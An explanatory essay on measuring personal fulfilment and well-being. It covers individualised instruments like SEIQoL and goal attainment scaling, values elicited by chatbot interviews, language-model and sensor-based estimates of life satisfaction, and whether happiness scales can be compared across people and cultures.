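A widely used individualised measure is the Schedule for the Evaluation of Individual Quality of Life, or SEIQoL. Its short version is an interview with three steps, which Burckhardt, Fleischer and Berg (2020), in *Agreement between the Schedule for the Evaluation of Individual Quality of Life-Direct*, describe:

1. The person names the five areas of life that matter most to them.
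2. They rate how each area is going, from 0 to 100.
3. They divide a pie chart among the five areas to show how much each one matters relative to the others.

The interviewer then multiplies each rating by its share of the pie and adds up the results. Suppose Amara names her choir, her sister, her work, her friends and her health. She gives them 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the pie, and rates them 80, 90, 30, 75 and 70:

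index = 0.30 × 80 + 0.25 × 90 + 0.20 × 30 + 0.15 × 75 + 0.10 × 70 ≈ 71

In Burckhardt and colleagues' study of heart-surgery patients in Germany, physical health, family and partnership each appeared on more than half of the patients' lists. About a quarter of patients named nature or their garden, but none of the four standard questionnaires has a separate question about this.

SEIQoL can give very different results from a standard health questionnaire. Toloraia, Elsas and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative analysis of health-related and individual quality of life*, gave both to 48 people with Parkinson's disease, and the total scores correlated at only −.08. High scores on the health questionnaire mean worse health, so a correlation near −1 would have meant close agreement. Four of the questionnaire's eight sections, including mobility and communication, correlated with SEIQoL at about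 −.35. The weak overall correlation suggests that the two measure different things, but it can't show which better reflects how well these people's lives were going.

The interview takes between 5 and 50 minutes, so Burckhardt and colleagues tried replacing it with a paper form. They had 99 patients complete both versions in random order, about a day apart. Average scores were almost the same, but individual patients' scores often differed. The researchers had decided beforehand to tolerate a difference of 10 points, but for 95% of patients the difference fell between −31 and +36. Some of this may be because patients felt better or worse a day later. But the researchers had copied each patient's five areas from the first version to the second, so the differences would probably have been larger if patients had named their areas again.

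One problem with the paper version was that patients marked the importance of each area on a separate line, and they marked nearly everything as about equally important. The pie chart used in the interviews forced them to take from one area to give to another. The weights for physical health had a standard deviation of 11.9 percentage points in the interviews and 2.5 on paper. A developer who turns SEIQoL into a web form or a chatbot should therefore keep the forced trade-off and test the new version against the interview.

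### Scoring people against their own goals

Goal attainment scaling measures how well people meet specific goals. *Goal attainment scaling* (Kiresuk and Sherman, 1968) introduced the method for evaluating mental health programmes whose patients had different goals. Before the programme starts, each person agrees on a five-level scale for every goal. The expected result scores 0, better results score +1 or +2, and worse ones score −1 or −2. If Amara expects her choir to give three concerts this year, four concerts might score +1 and five or more +2, while two might score −1 and one or none −2.

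A formula then combines the goals. In the version that Turner Stokes (2017), in *Goal Attainment Scaling*, gives for practical use, *x* is the result for each goal and *w* is its weight:

T = 50 + 10Σ*wx* / √(0.7Σ*w*² + 0.3(Σ*w*)²)

The square root puts people with different numbers of goals on a common scale. If each result has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and every pair of goals correlates at 0.3, the square root is the standard deviation of Σ*wx*, so T has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The 0.3 is a conventional value that Kiresuk and Sherman thought typical, but it may be wrong for a particular person. For example, someone whose goals compete for the same free evenings may have results that correlate negatively.

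Suppose Amara has three goals with weights of 2, 3 and 1, and her results are +1, +1 and −1. Then Σ*wx* = 2 + 3 − 1 = 4, Σ*w*² = 14 and (Σ*w*)² = 36, so:

T = 50 + 40 / √(9.8 + 10.8) ≈ 58.8

If she had set every goal one level lower, the same year's work would have earned +2, +2 and 0, Σ*wx* would have been 10, and T would have been about 72.0, a gain of 13 points. Weights can be abused too. *Balance and Coordination Improvements in Children and Adolescents with Autism Spectrum Disorder* describes setting them by multiplying importance by difficulty, which gives people a reason to exaggerate the difficulty of goals they are sure to reach.

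Easy goals raise a group's average score. If people set goals realistically, they should beat them about as often as they miss them, and the average should be near 50. A coach whose clients average 65 is either exceptionally good or lets them aim low, and the scores alone don't show which.

A randomised trial can compare groups fairly even if it can't stop people from setting easy goals. In *Goal Attainment Among Older Adults With Ischemic Heart Disease*, each participant set a goal before the researchers assigned anyone to a group, and each scale was checked for relevance and precision. Easy goals would then have inflated both groups' scores about equally. A trial would lose this safeguard if an AI coach helped its own users set their goals after the groups had formed.

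Two other weaknesses are harder to fix. *Feasibility, reliability and validity of a modified approach to goal attainment scaling* reports the criticism that the steps on a scale may be unequal. Going from two concerts to three might take one phone call, while going from three to four might mean finding a new hall, yet each adds one point. The score also depends on who gives it. *On the validity of goal attainment scaling as an outcome measure* found that therapists' ratings of goal attainment predicted other outcomes of mental health treatment poorly. Clients' own ratings predicted them better, but even those did not correlate significantly with how well the clients adjusted to life in the community.

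### Whether acting on one's values comes first

Anyone who uses these measures to improve lives assumes that people do better when they succeed at what they value. Merely holding a value doesn't seem to help much. *Values and Subjective Well-Being* (Schwartz and Sortheix, 2018) reviews studies that asked people how important ten broad values, such as achievement, benevolence and power, were to them. The correlations with well-being were mostly weak and often inconsistent. In Israel, for instance, valuing power correlated with life satisfaction at .27 among 40 business students and at −.26 among 42 psychology students.

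Acting on one's values has a more consistent link with well-being, but either one could cause the other. Hanel, Tunç and colleagues (2023), in *Value fulfillment and well-being*, tried to find out which comes first. They asked 184 people in Europe, India and Türkiye to complete a short survey on nine evenings, which produced 1,434 observations. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how far they had acted that day in line with five values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement and conformity. The researchers also combined participants' ratings of their mood, satisfaction, motivation and sleep into a measure of positive well-being, and their ratings of stress, anxiety and depression into a measure of negative well-being.

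The links between well-being and acting on one's values ran in both directions, but mostly involved different values. The paper's abstract and tables differ slightly; the results here are from the tables, using the researchers' threshold of *p* < 0.01. People had higher positive well-being the day after acting on self-direction (a coefficient of 0.11), conformity (0.06) or hedonism (0.05). Acting on hedonism also preceded lower negative well-being. Higher positive well-being preceded more fulfilment of achievement (0.17) and stimulation (0.12) the next day. An earlier diary study that Hanel and colleagues cite found that well-being preceded acting on one's values, but not the reverse.

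The timing is weak evidence that acting on one's values causes well-being. Hanel and colleagues' equation for predicting well-being doesn't include the previous day's well-being, so a good week could explain why someone both acts on their values on Monday and feels well on Tuesday. Participants also judged their own actions, and a cheerful person may remember the day generously, so an assistant might raise these ratings just by cheering people up.

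Hanel and colleagues also found no significant evidence that acting on a value was more strongly linked to well-being for people who had rated that value as important. This casts some doubt on measures that weight areas of life by importance, though a study of this size could easily miss a modest difference.

### Values in a person's own words

SEIQoL would record Amara's choir as a single word, which doesn't show what she values about it. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute use a language model to find out what people value. They define values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might want one that is open and that is quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the second criterion reflects a value.

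Their interviewer is a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4. It usually begins by asking what someone pays attention to when making a certain kind of choice. If the person replies with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot can ask what good the rule protects. If the person is stuck, it can ask for a story from their life or about someone they admire. It then checks that the person values the criteria for their own sake and writes a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of what the person looks for. The person can edit the card until it fits.

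The detail matters because people use the same word for different values. On the researchers' sample cards for honesty, one person pays attention to the limits of the evidence, another to how a listener might misunderstand, and a third to whether the words feel true to who they are. Amara's card might mention the moment when a shy singer first risks a solo. An assistant given this card could suggest teaching abroad, but a rating of 80 for "choir" would give it no reason to.

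Klingefjord and colleagues tested the process on 500 people, representative of the United States by age, sex and politics. Each discussed what ChatGPT should consider when answering one of three contentious questions, such as a request for advice from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The process took a median of 15 minutes. About 97% ended up with a card, and 89% felt the process represented them well. These figures are promising, but people may readily approve of a well-written description of themselves, and advising a stranger is different from deciding what would make one's own life go well. A stricter test would be to interview people about their own lives twice, with a different model each time, and check whether the cards matched.

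Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, generalise the idea into "thick models of value". They argue that a ranking of preferences leaves out people's reasons, so a man who puts his career before his relationships looks the same whether he is ambitious or under pressure from his family. Free text can record the reasons, but it can equally record slogans and passing moods. A thick model restricts what counts as a value without dictating which values to hold. It might accept only criteria that matter for their own sake. An assistant using one might learn that a user who asks about healthy living wants vitality and joy in movement rather than the best blood test results. Edelman and colleagues call the approach "still mostly theoretical", and their main worked example is the values-card experiment.

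Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Meaning Is Not A Metric* that a score records how much meaning something has but not what the meaning is, and that standardising answers removes the context that would explain it. They want language models to write rich descriptions like those anthropologists write. The paper is a position paper with no experiment, and it is mainly about what things mean within a culture rather than in one person's life.

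Kommers and colleagues are right that a number can't replace the description, but a developer can't tell from a description alone whether a product helped a thousand people. Their most concrete proposal also relies on numbers. A model would write a scoring guide for each case and apply it, while human experts checked a sample. This seems sensible if the description stays attached to the score, so that people can look up what a 3 meant. But they also cite evidence that people rate the same events as more or less meaningful depending on the story around them. A model that helps someone describe their life could therefore raise the score just by telling a better story.

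Turning descriptions into scores is also unreliable when people do it. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed short statements by 1,500 people in 75 countries about how AI should behave. They labelled the values in each statement and measured agreement between labellers on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.49 between two people and 0.55 between a person and a language model. The model did about as well as a second person, but both figures are too low to justify relying on a single labeller's reading of one person's values.

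### When a person's aims change

People's aims can change between measurements. Doctors see this in ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses people. Scores for physical health fall as it progresses, but people with severe impairments often rate their overall quality of life as high, according to *Towards clinical application of implantable brain–computer interfaces for people with late-stage ALS*. Researchers call this response shift. One explanation, given in *Modelling disease course in amyotrophic lateral Sclerosis*, is that patients change their minds about what contributes most to their quality of life.

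SEIQoL is especially sensitive to such changes because people name their areas afresh each time. Suppose Amara takes the job abroad and repeats the interview a year later:

| Area | Weight before | Rating before | Rating abroad | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choir | 30% | 80 | 10 | Not named |
| Sister | 25% | 90 | 40 | 10% |
| Work | 20% | 30 | 95 | 40% |
| Old friends | 15% | 75 | 20 | Not named |
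| Health | 10% | 70 | 70 | 10% |
| Colleagues | Not named | – | 60 | 20% |
| Mountain walking | Not named | – | 80 | 20% |

Her index was 71 before she left. It is now 77 by her new list, so the move appears to have been a modest success, but it is 42 by her old list. Using only the new list hides that lower score, while goal attainment scaling has the opposite fault of scoring her by her old goals even if she had good reasons to drop them. An evaluator who keeps both lists can see that her aims have changed, but still has to decide which list should count.

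The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't make some choices in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and picking the best. Her main example is having a first child. Parents learn something from it that they couldn't have learned any other way, and it can change what they care about. Amara likewise can't know what her life abroad would be like for the person she would become there. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice can ask whether they want to discover who they would become.

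Critics reply that Amara could learn from people who have already made the move. If 80 out of 100 similar emigrants are glad they went, that is evidence for going, even if she can't picture living there. Paul worries that people who follow such figures over their own perspective are no longer really running their own lives. The figures also don't solve the original problem, because the 80 are judging by the values they acquired after moving.

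Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who set out to change their values. A student might take a music appreciation class because she wants to love music that now bores her. She knows she only dimly grasps what is good about it, so her present taste is the wrong standard for judging her progress. On this view, Amara's new list deserves more weight if she went abroad to become someone who loved her work and the mountains than if she just stopped thinking about the choir.

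The standard isn't available until the person has changed, and approval afterwards proves little, since a man who has joined a cult may also say that he used to understand nothing. Edelman and colleagues suggest counting a new value as an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in the old one, or shows how to balance it with others. Klingefjord and colleagues similarly showed participants stories about people who moved from one value to another and asked whether those people had become wiser. But GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and the researchers acknowledge that its biases could affect the results.

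Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), gives every self a say. The value of a life is a weighted average of the values that the person's past, present and future selves assign to it:

value = *w*(past) × *u*(past) + *w*(present) × *u*(present) + *w*(future) × *u*(future)

Suppose the younger Amara who founded the choir would rate life at home 9 and life abroad 3, while present Amara rates them 7 and 6. If she stays, her future self will rate life at home 8. If she goes, her future self will rate life abroad 9. With weights of 0.2 for her younger self, 0.5 for her present self and 0.3 for her future self, staying scores 7.7 and going scores 6.3. If the weights are instead 0, 0.3 and 0.7, staying still scores 7.7, but going scores 8.1.

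The answer therefore depends on weights that Pettigrew thinks reasonable people can set differently. Giving future selves a lot of weight also favours any option that makes people easy to please. For example, an app might leave Amara content to do nothing but scroll. Present Amara rates that life 3, but her future self would rate it 10, so with the second set of weights it scores 7.9, higher than staying with her choir. Giving present Amara at least half the weight would prevent this, but it would also count against changes whose value she can't yet appreciate.

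## Estimating fulfilment from data instead of asking

Amara might agree to a long interview about her life once a year, but not every week. Governments have the same problem on a larger scale, because surveys are expensive, people get tired of them, and some countries rarely or never run them. But people produce text and behavioural data every day. A system could use Amara's messages, calendar and phone data to estimate how she would have answered the interview questions.

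Researchers usually begin by choosing signals, such as the words people write or how far they walk. They collect questionnaire answers from the same people, fit a model that predicts the answers from the signals, and test it on people whose answers they didn't use to fit it. Without that test, a model with thousands of signals can look accurate by fitting coincidences. If the only two people who mention kayaks happen to be very satisfied, the model will predict higher satisfaction for anyone who mentions kayaks. A stricter test uses people from somewhere else. In *Estimating Longitudinal Changes in Workday Happiness From Daily Report Texts Among Employees*, for example, researchers trained a model on daily work reports from one company and tested it at another.

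A researcher can describe a person to a large language model and ask for a numerical estimate of that person's satisfaction, without first collecting self-reports. The model can draw on its training data, which already contain a great deal about what makes people satisfied.

### Life satisfaction in 64 countries

Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, tested this shortcut on 64,000 people from the World Values Survey, 1,000 from each of 64 countries. They wrote a short description of each person using up to 46 facts, such as age, job, health, religion and perceived freedom. They then asked four language models to estimate how satisfied that person was with life, from 0 to 10. For comparison, they fitted two ordinary regressions to the real answers of 80% of the people and tested every method on the other 20%.

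The regressions were wrong by 1.37 points on average, GPT-4o mini and LLaMA 3.3 70B by 1.57, and Gemma 3 27B by 1.80. Claude 3.5 Haiku's average error was between 1.57 and 1.80. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports a standard deviation of 2.28 for the real answers. If those answers followed a bell curve, guessing the average score for everyone would be wrong by about 0.8 × 2.28 ≈ 1.8 points. Compared with that rough benchmark, the regressions' error was about a quarter smaller and Gemma's was almost the same.

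The comparison is somewhat unfair to the language models because the regressions were fitted to about 51,000 real answers and the language models to none. The survey's scale also starts at 1, while the scale in the prompts started at 0. Gemma's guesses averaged 6.0 and the real answers averaged 7.0, so part of its error is a constant offset that a small sample of real answers would correct.

All the methods made their largest errors on people who rated their lives 4 or below, and the language models did worst. Some of this is unavoidable. A well-calibrated model pulls its guesses towards the average whenever its evidence is weak. If its estimates correlate with the real answers at *r*, someone whose real answer is *y* gets, on average:

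estimate = mean + *r*² × (*y* − mean)

If people's answers average 7 and the estimates correlate with them at .6, a person who would answer 2 gets an estimate of 7 − 0.36 × 5 = 5.2. A charity that used these estimates to find miserable people would miss many of them.

The language models also underestimated how much income and perceived freedom affect life satisfaction, overestimated the effects of education and democracy, and exaggerated the harm of unemployment and poor health. They understated differences between countries too. After adjusting for people's circumstances, actual life satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it, but the models' estimates mostly stayed within half a point of the US level. They missed the unusually high satisfaction of Mexico, Colombia and Peru. Errors were larger in countries with lower incomes and less internet access, which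 probably supply less of the text that models learn from.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspected that the models relied on how similar things sound. To test this, they wrote fake research papers claiming, for instance, that people who hear unicorn voices every day are more satisfied and people with a dinosaur companion are less so. They put the papers in the models' prompts and asked how satisfied people would be with one of these traits or one of five in between, such as befriending creatures that speak riddles. The papers didn't mention the five traits in between, but the estimates from GPT, Gemma and LaMA changed smoothly from one end to the other. Reversing the papers' claims reversed the trend, and fake papers on unrelated topics produced no trend. Claude's estimates moved the same way, but too little to distinguish from its estimates with the unrelated papers.

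The experiment seems to support a weaker conclusion than the researchers', which is that the models follow linguistic associations without understanding the concepts. A person who believed the papers might also guess that similar creatures have similar effects, and there is no right answer about riddles. But the experiment does show how a model could come to overrate education, because people often write about it alongside success.

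Claude rated life satisfaction in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe about level with the United States or higher, after adjusting for people's circumstances. When the researchers told it that average life satisfaction in sub-Saharan countries is usually lower than elsewhere, its estimates for all four fell and its errors there shrank but didn't disappear. Its estimates for Latin America and other regions also changed, although the added sentence wasn't about them. Writing that sentence required survey data from sub-Saharan Africa.

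### Newer models

The four models were small ones from 2024 and 2025. In September 2026, Powdthavee ran a similar test on 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories, using six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, 2026). All six still made people look too alike. Within income groups, the average standard deviation was 2.17 for real answers, 1.64 for Gemini's estimates (24% lower) and between 0.86 and 1.02 for the other five models' estimates (53% to 60% lower). The older models had reduced the overall spread by 41% to 53%, so there is little sign of progress apart from Gemini.

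The newer models got the pattern of the spread broadly right. Life satisfaction varies more among poorer people than among richer people, and all six models reproduced this. Claude did so even when Powdthavee removed income from the descriptions, presumably because facts such as occupation and hardship carry much of the same information. The models could therefore help a government decide which groups to survey more closely, but they can't replace the survey because they often misjudged how many people in each group were very dissatisfied.

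Ordinary regression also reduced the spread in Powdthavee's data, as the formula above implies. The study measured spread rather than error about individuals, so it doesn't show whether newer models now predict individuals as accurately as regression does. Three of the six models also ran with their reasoning switched off, which may have made their predictions worse.

### A person's own words

Estimates improve much more when people describe their own lives. Kjell, Sikström and colleagues (2022), in *Natural language analyzed with AI-based transformers predict traditional subjective well-being measures*, asked 608 people to write words and short texts about their satisfaction with life and their harmony in life, meaning balance and connection with their surroundings. A language model called BERT converted each answer into numbers that reflect what words mean in context, so "great" gets different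 numbers in "I feel great" and "a great personal loss". A regression then estimated questionnaire scores from those numbers. The estimates correlated with people's real scores at .80 for satisfaction and .85 for harmony.

Later results have been weaker. *Predicting Psychological and Subjective Well-being through Language-based Assessment* (Mesquiti, Cosme and colleagues, 2023) found correlations of .16 to .63 with a similar method. A later account of the work, *Language-based assessments can predict psychological and subjective well-being*, reports that GPT-4 reached .75 for life satisfaction but only .49 for autonomy. Autonomy is closer to self-realisation than life satisfaction is, so self-realisation may be the harder part of fulfilment to estimate from text.

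The estimates can also make different qualities look more alike than they are. In Kjell and colleagues' study, people's real scores for satisfaction and harmony correlated at .85, but the estimated scores correlated at .96. A system that estimated Amara's achievement and relationships from the same text might likewise give her two middling scores when she would have given herself a 3 and an 8.

In *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection*, Luongo, Marocco and Milano (2026) estimated depression and worry from written answers without training on questionnaire scores. They represented texts as points in a space where similar meanings lie close together, drew a line from words such as "happy" to words such as "sad", and scored each answer by its position along the line. These scores correlated with questionnaire scores at up to .87 for depression and .75 for worry. Single words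 and short phrases worked better than whole paragraphs, which often mix good and bad news. But the sample was only 145 people, some of whom answered twice, and they were asked whether they had been depressed or worried, so their answers were close to questionnaire responses written in prose.

Text that people write for other reasons is much less informative. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2017), in *Building a profile of subjective well-being for social media users*, estimated life satisfaction from Facebook posts with a correlation of .36. Bonner, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The assessment of psychological richness, meaning, and happiness*, studied the posts of 2,644 American employees. Their best models reached correlations of .29 for meaning, .27 for happiness and .21 for psychological richness, which is having a varied and interesting life. Age, gender, income and education alone gave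 .26, .23 and .13, so the posts added little except for richness. Happier people wrote more about family and birthdays and swore less.

### Phones and watches

Phones and watches record behaviour without requiring people to write anything. In *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data*, 245 people with depression answered 15 short questions about their mood, interest and pleasure on 23,812 occasions. Models trained on data from 195 of them predicted the other 50 people's answers to 12 of the questions better than chance. A model can do better than chance and still be wrong about most of the times when a person feels bad.

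There is little evidence over longer periods. *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction*, a review of depression research, screened 12,997 articles and found nine studies that followed people with sensors for at least 12 weeks. Only one could detect whether someone was getting worse, relapsing or recovering.

Studies of this kind can overstate a model's accuracy if they mix differences between people with changes within one person. Suppose Rosa reports a mood of about 4 every day and Sam about 7. A model that identifies whose phone the data came from will achieve a high correlation even if it fails to detect that Rosa had a bad week. *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data* describes a design that avoids this problem by requiring the sensor model to predict how a person feels more accurately than that person's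 own average does.

Sensor studies mostly concern mood and symptoms, not achievement or growth. Amara's phone could record that she spent Thursday evening in a hall with twenty other people, but not that a shy singer finally sang her solo, which is what Amara valued about the evening.

### Right about a country, wrong about a person

An average error of 1.37 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.7 if the errors follow a bell curve. The 95% margin for one person is therefore about 3.4 points, so someone with an estimate of 6 might answer anything from 2.6 to 9.4. Random errors largely cancel in a national average, as they do with questionnaires, but errors shared by a whole group remain. If a model rates every Kenyan one point too high, averaging its estimates for a million Kenyans won't reduce that error.

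A correlation converts into a margin for one person in a similar way:

margin = 1.96 × standard deviation × √(1 − *r*²)

The margins below use the standard deviation of 2.28 from the 64-country data for every study. They are rough, partly because real scores can't go above 10.

| Basis of the estimate | Correlation with self-reports | Margin for one person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; everyone gets the average | 0 | ±4.5 |
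| Facebook posts, for meaning (Bonner and colleagues) | .29 | ±4.3 |
| Facebook posts, for life satisfaction (Chen and colleagues) | .36 | ±4.2 |
| Answers about one's life, read by GPT-4 | .75 | ±3.0 |
| Answers about one's life, read by a trained model (Kjell and colleagues) | .80 | ±2.7 |

Even the best of these margins is too wide for advising Amara about her job.

More data about a person helps, but perhaps less than developers hope. A digital twin is a language model that uses a record of what a particular person has said to answer new questions as that person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes twins that Park and colleagues built from interviews. On a general social survey, the twins predicted participants' answers 83% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Models given only demographic data reached 74% on the same measure.

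How researchers calculate a correlation also matters. Nearly everyone agrees more strongly with "I love my family" than with "I enjoy queuing", so a model that gives the same typical answers for every person will correlate well with most individuals across a list of questions, even though it uses no information about them. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) instead calculates correlations across people for each question, and finds them about as weak as the correlation between height and intelligence. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found that building personas from people's earlier survey answers improved the match with the overall distribution of answers, but the personas were still limited at predicting individuals. In personality tests, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that low average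 errors often came from guessing close to the typical score.

### The ceiling on accuracy

Noise in a questionnaire limits how well anything can predict its scores. Kjell and colleagues took the scales' reliabilities, .71 to .84, as the upper limit. That limit is right for a second, equally noisy measure. A perfect measure of the same quality could correlate with the scale at the square root of its reliability, or √0.84 ≈ .92, so their result of .85 for harmony is possible even though it exceeds .84.

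A more serious limit is that a model trained on self-reports learns to reproduce their faults. If Delphine sincerely rates her marriage 9 because she doesn't know about the affair, a perfect model will predict 9. If a man rates his life highly because he has lowered his standards, the model will predict that high rating too. An estimate of life satisfaction also measures the parts of fulfilment only indirectly. Butler and Kern found that life satisfaction correlated with accomplishment at .65. If text reveals accomplishment only through its link with life satisfaction, an estimate that correlates with satisfaction at .80 will correlate with accomplishment at only .80 × .65 = .52.

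Text might sometimes contain information that a rating leaves out. *Computational Language Assessments of Harmony in Life* reports that scores from people's descriptions of harmony correlated with how cooperatively they behaved in a game, while their ratings did not. Kjell and colleagues found a correlation of only .18, and two of them had co-founded a company that uses such assessments. Still, estimates are worth comparing with behaviour, because a model that can only reproduce questionnaire answers can't help find errors in them.

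Estimates also miss events that the data don't record. Pataranutaporn and colleagues point out that neither regression nor a language model can detect a bereavement or divorce that no question covers. Amara's estimated score could stay at 7 for months after her sister's death.

### What people will let a system read

Privacy rules out some signals researchers would like to use. *Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping Across Health Conditions* describes predicting people's feelings from their location, call logs, movement and microphone. A microphone also records Amara's friends, who may not have agreed to take part. Bonner and colleagues read posts only with written consent, and only from people in full-time work who had written at least 500 words. If unhappy people are more likely to refuse, a model will have the least data on the people for whom its estimates are already worst.

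Using text written by AI avoids the problem of consent. De Duro, Franchino and Stella (2026), in *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics*, had language models play invented people, fill in questionnaires and explain their answers. Features of the invented people and their explanations accounted for 70.8% of the variation in their life satisfaction scores. The problem is that the same AI had produced both the scores and the explanations. When the researchers applied their depression models to real speech from 63 depressed patients and 52 other people, the models classified at most 68% correctly, compared with the 55% they would have got right by labelling everyone depressed.

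The words people choose to describe their satisfaction are the most accurate signal and among the least intrusive. In Kjell and colleagues' study, about ten such words were enough for a correlation of .75, far higher than anyone got from Facebook posts. An assistant could ask Amara for ten words a month without reading her messages.

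## Comparing answers between people and cultures

Amara and her sister each rate their relationships 8 out of 10, but those relationships may not be equally good, because the sisters may turn their feelings into numbers differently. The Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* calls the way a person does this a reporting function, and gives two conditions for taking answers at face value. Every step on the scale has to represent the same change in feeling, so that moving from 3 to 4 is as big an improvement as moving from 8 to 9. Each number also has to mean the same thing to everyone and keep that meaning over time. The sisters could meet the second condition but not the first if, for instance, they both used 9 and 10 almost interchangeably.

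### Why order isn't enough

Suppose two groups of ten people describe themselves as "not too happy" (1), "pretty happy" (2) or "very happy" (3). Group A gives four 1s and six 3s, and group B gives nine 2s and one 3. The means are 2.2 for A and 2.1 for B, so A seems happier. But the labels only put the answers in order. If being pretty happy is nearly as good as being very happy, 2.8 might be a better code for it than 2. Group A's mean stays at 2.2 because nobody in it chose the middle answer, while B's rises to 2.82, so B now seems happier.

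This can happen because each group is ahead at one of the two steps. Everyone in B is above "not too happy", compared with 60% of A, but 60% of A is "very happy", compared with 10% of B. So:

A's lead = 0.5 × (gap between 2 and 3) − 0.4 × (gap between 1 and 2)

Equal gaps of 1 put A ahead by 0.1, while gaps of 0.2 and 1.8 put it behind by 0.62. If A had been ahead at both steps, no coding that kept the order could have put B ahead. Comparing medians would also avoid the problem, since the median answer is "very happy" in A and "pretty happy" in B under any such coding. But the median doesn't reflect how miserable A's four unhappy people are.

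*The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) argues that this problem undermines much of what researchers have concluded from happiness surveys. Researchers often assume that underlying happiness follows a bell curve in each group, then compare the estimated means. The paper shows that the resulting ranking is secure only if the two curves have exactly the same spread. Suppose one group has a mean of 5.2 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The survey answers would fit just as well if true happiness were *e* raised to the power of these values, which stretches the top of the scale. Each group's mean then becomes *e*^(original mean + variance/2), or about 299 for the first group and 457 for the second. The second group now ranks higher because it has more extremely happy people.

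In *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results*, Bond and Lang looked at nine well-known research areas and found none where the data met the conditions for ranking groups without such assumptions. The findings at stake include comparisons between countries, the U-shaped relation between happiness and age, and the effects of marriage, children and disability. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) points out that Bond and Lang's setup also assumes that everyone has the same reporting function. Differences in how people use the scale are a further problem.

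### How much distortion a reversal needs

Bond and Lang show that reversals are possible, but not that they are likely. Ratings predict what people do, which is one reason to doubt that reversals are likely. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) used about 700,000 observations from surveys that had followed people in Germany, the UK and Australia for decades. Low ratings tended to precede what they call "get-me-out-of-here actions", such as leaving a neighbourhood, a partner or a job. A single rating predicted these actions better than a set of socioeconomic factors did. The relationship was close to a straight line, so a drop from 8 to 7 raised the chance of leaving by about as much as a drop from 4 to 3.

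A straight line between answers and actions doesn't prove that the steps between answers are equal. People might bunch their answers at the bottom of the scale and also put off quitting until a job is unbearable, and the two effects could cancel out. The line is also an average, so Amara could still call a job a 3 when her sister would call it a 5. Kaiser told INET Oxford, in *Feelings ratings are highly predictive of future behaviour*, that nobody knows whether the results hold in low- and middle-income countries.

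More direct evidence comes from Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, who worked out how uneven the steps on a scale must be before a result reverses. They measure unevenness as:

*C* = standard deviation of the gaps / largest standard deviation the gaps could have

*C* is 0 if all the gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale. On a three-point scale, it is the difference between the two gaps divided by their sum. The coding 1, 2.8, 3 has an extreme *C* of 1.6/2 = 0.8. But B overtakes A once the middle answer is worth more than about 2.11, where *C* is only 0.11.

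Kaiser and Lepinteur asked British and American adults to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and then drag sliders along a line to show how far apart they had considered the numbers to be. Among the 883 who passed attention and comprehension checks, the average *C* was 0.17 after adjustments, including one for half-hearted dragging. About 36% said they had meant the steps to be equal. In another test, people rated how tall they were from 0 to 10 and then reported their actual height. The average height at each rating implied a *C* of about 0.14.

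A distortion of 0.11 is therefore quite ordinary, and the ranking of A and B is fragile. A lead of 0.1 between groups of ten could also easily arise by chance, and results like that are the most likely to reverse. Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 papers in leading economics journals. About 60% of the estimates could change sign under some coding that keeps the answers in order, but only about 25% could do so under codings as mild as people's real scale use. Most of the estimates were for background variables that the papers didn't print. Estimates that the papers drew conclusions from almost never reversed under plausible codings if they were significant at the 5% level.

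This seems to answer most of Bond and Lang's worry about which group is ahead, at least for clear differences, but it doesn't justify claims about size. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the harm of unemployment relative to the benefit of income could vary substantially even under plausible codings of the answers. This makes it harder to derive the weights of the parts of fulfilment from surveys.

### Calibrating a person's scale

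Even if everyone spaced the numbers evenly, Amara's 8 could mean something different from her sister's. A calibration question has the same correct answer for everyone, so any differences in people's answers come from how they use the scale. It might ask people to rate how dark a grey square is, or to rate the life of an invented person from a short description, called a vignette.

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, developed a way to correct for scale use with such questions. The Unjournal's page on the paper, part of a project that publishes evaluations of research, describes the two quantities they estimate for each person. A shifter records where the person centres their answers, and a stretcher records how far they spread them out. In simplified form:

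answer = shift + stretch × actual level

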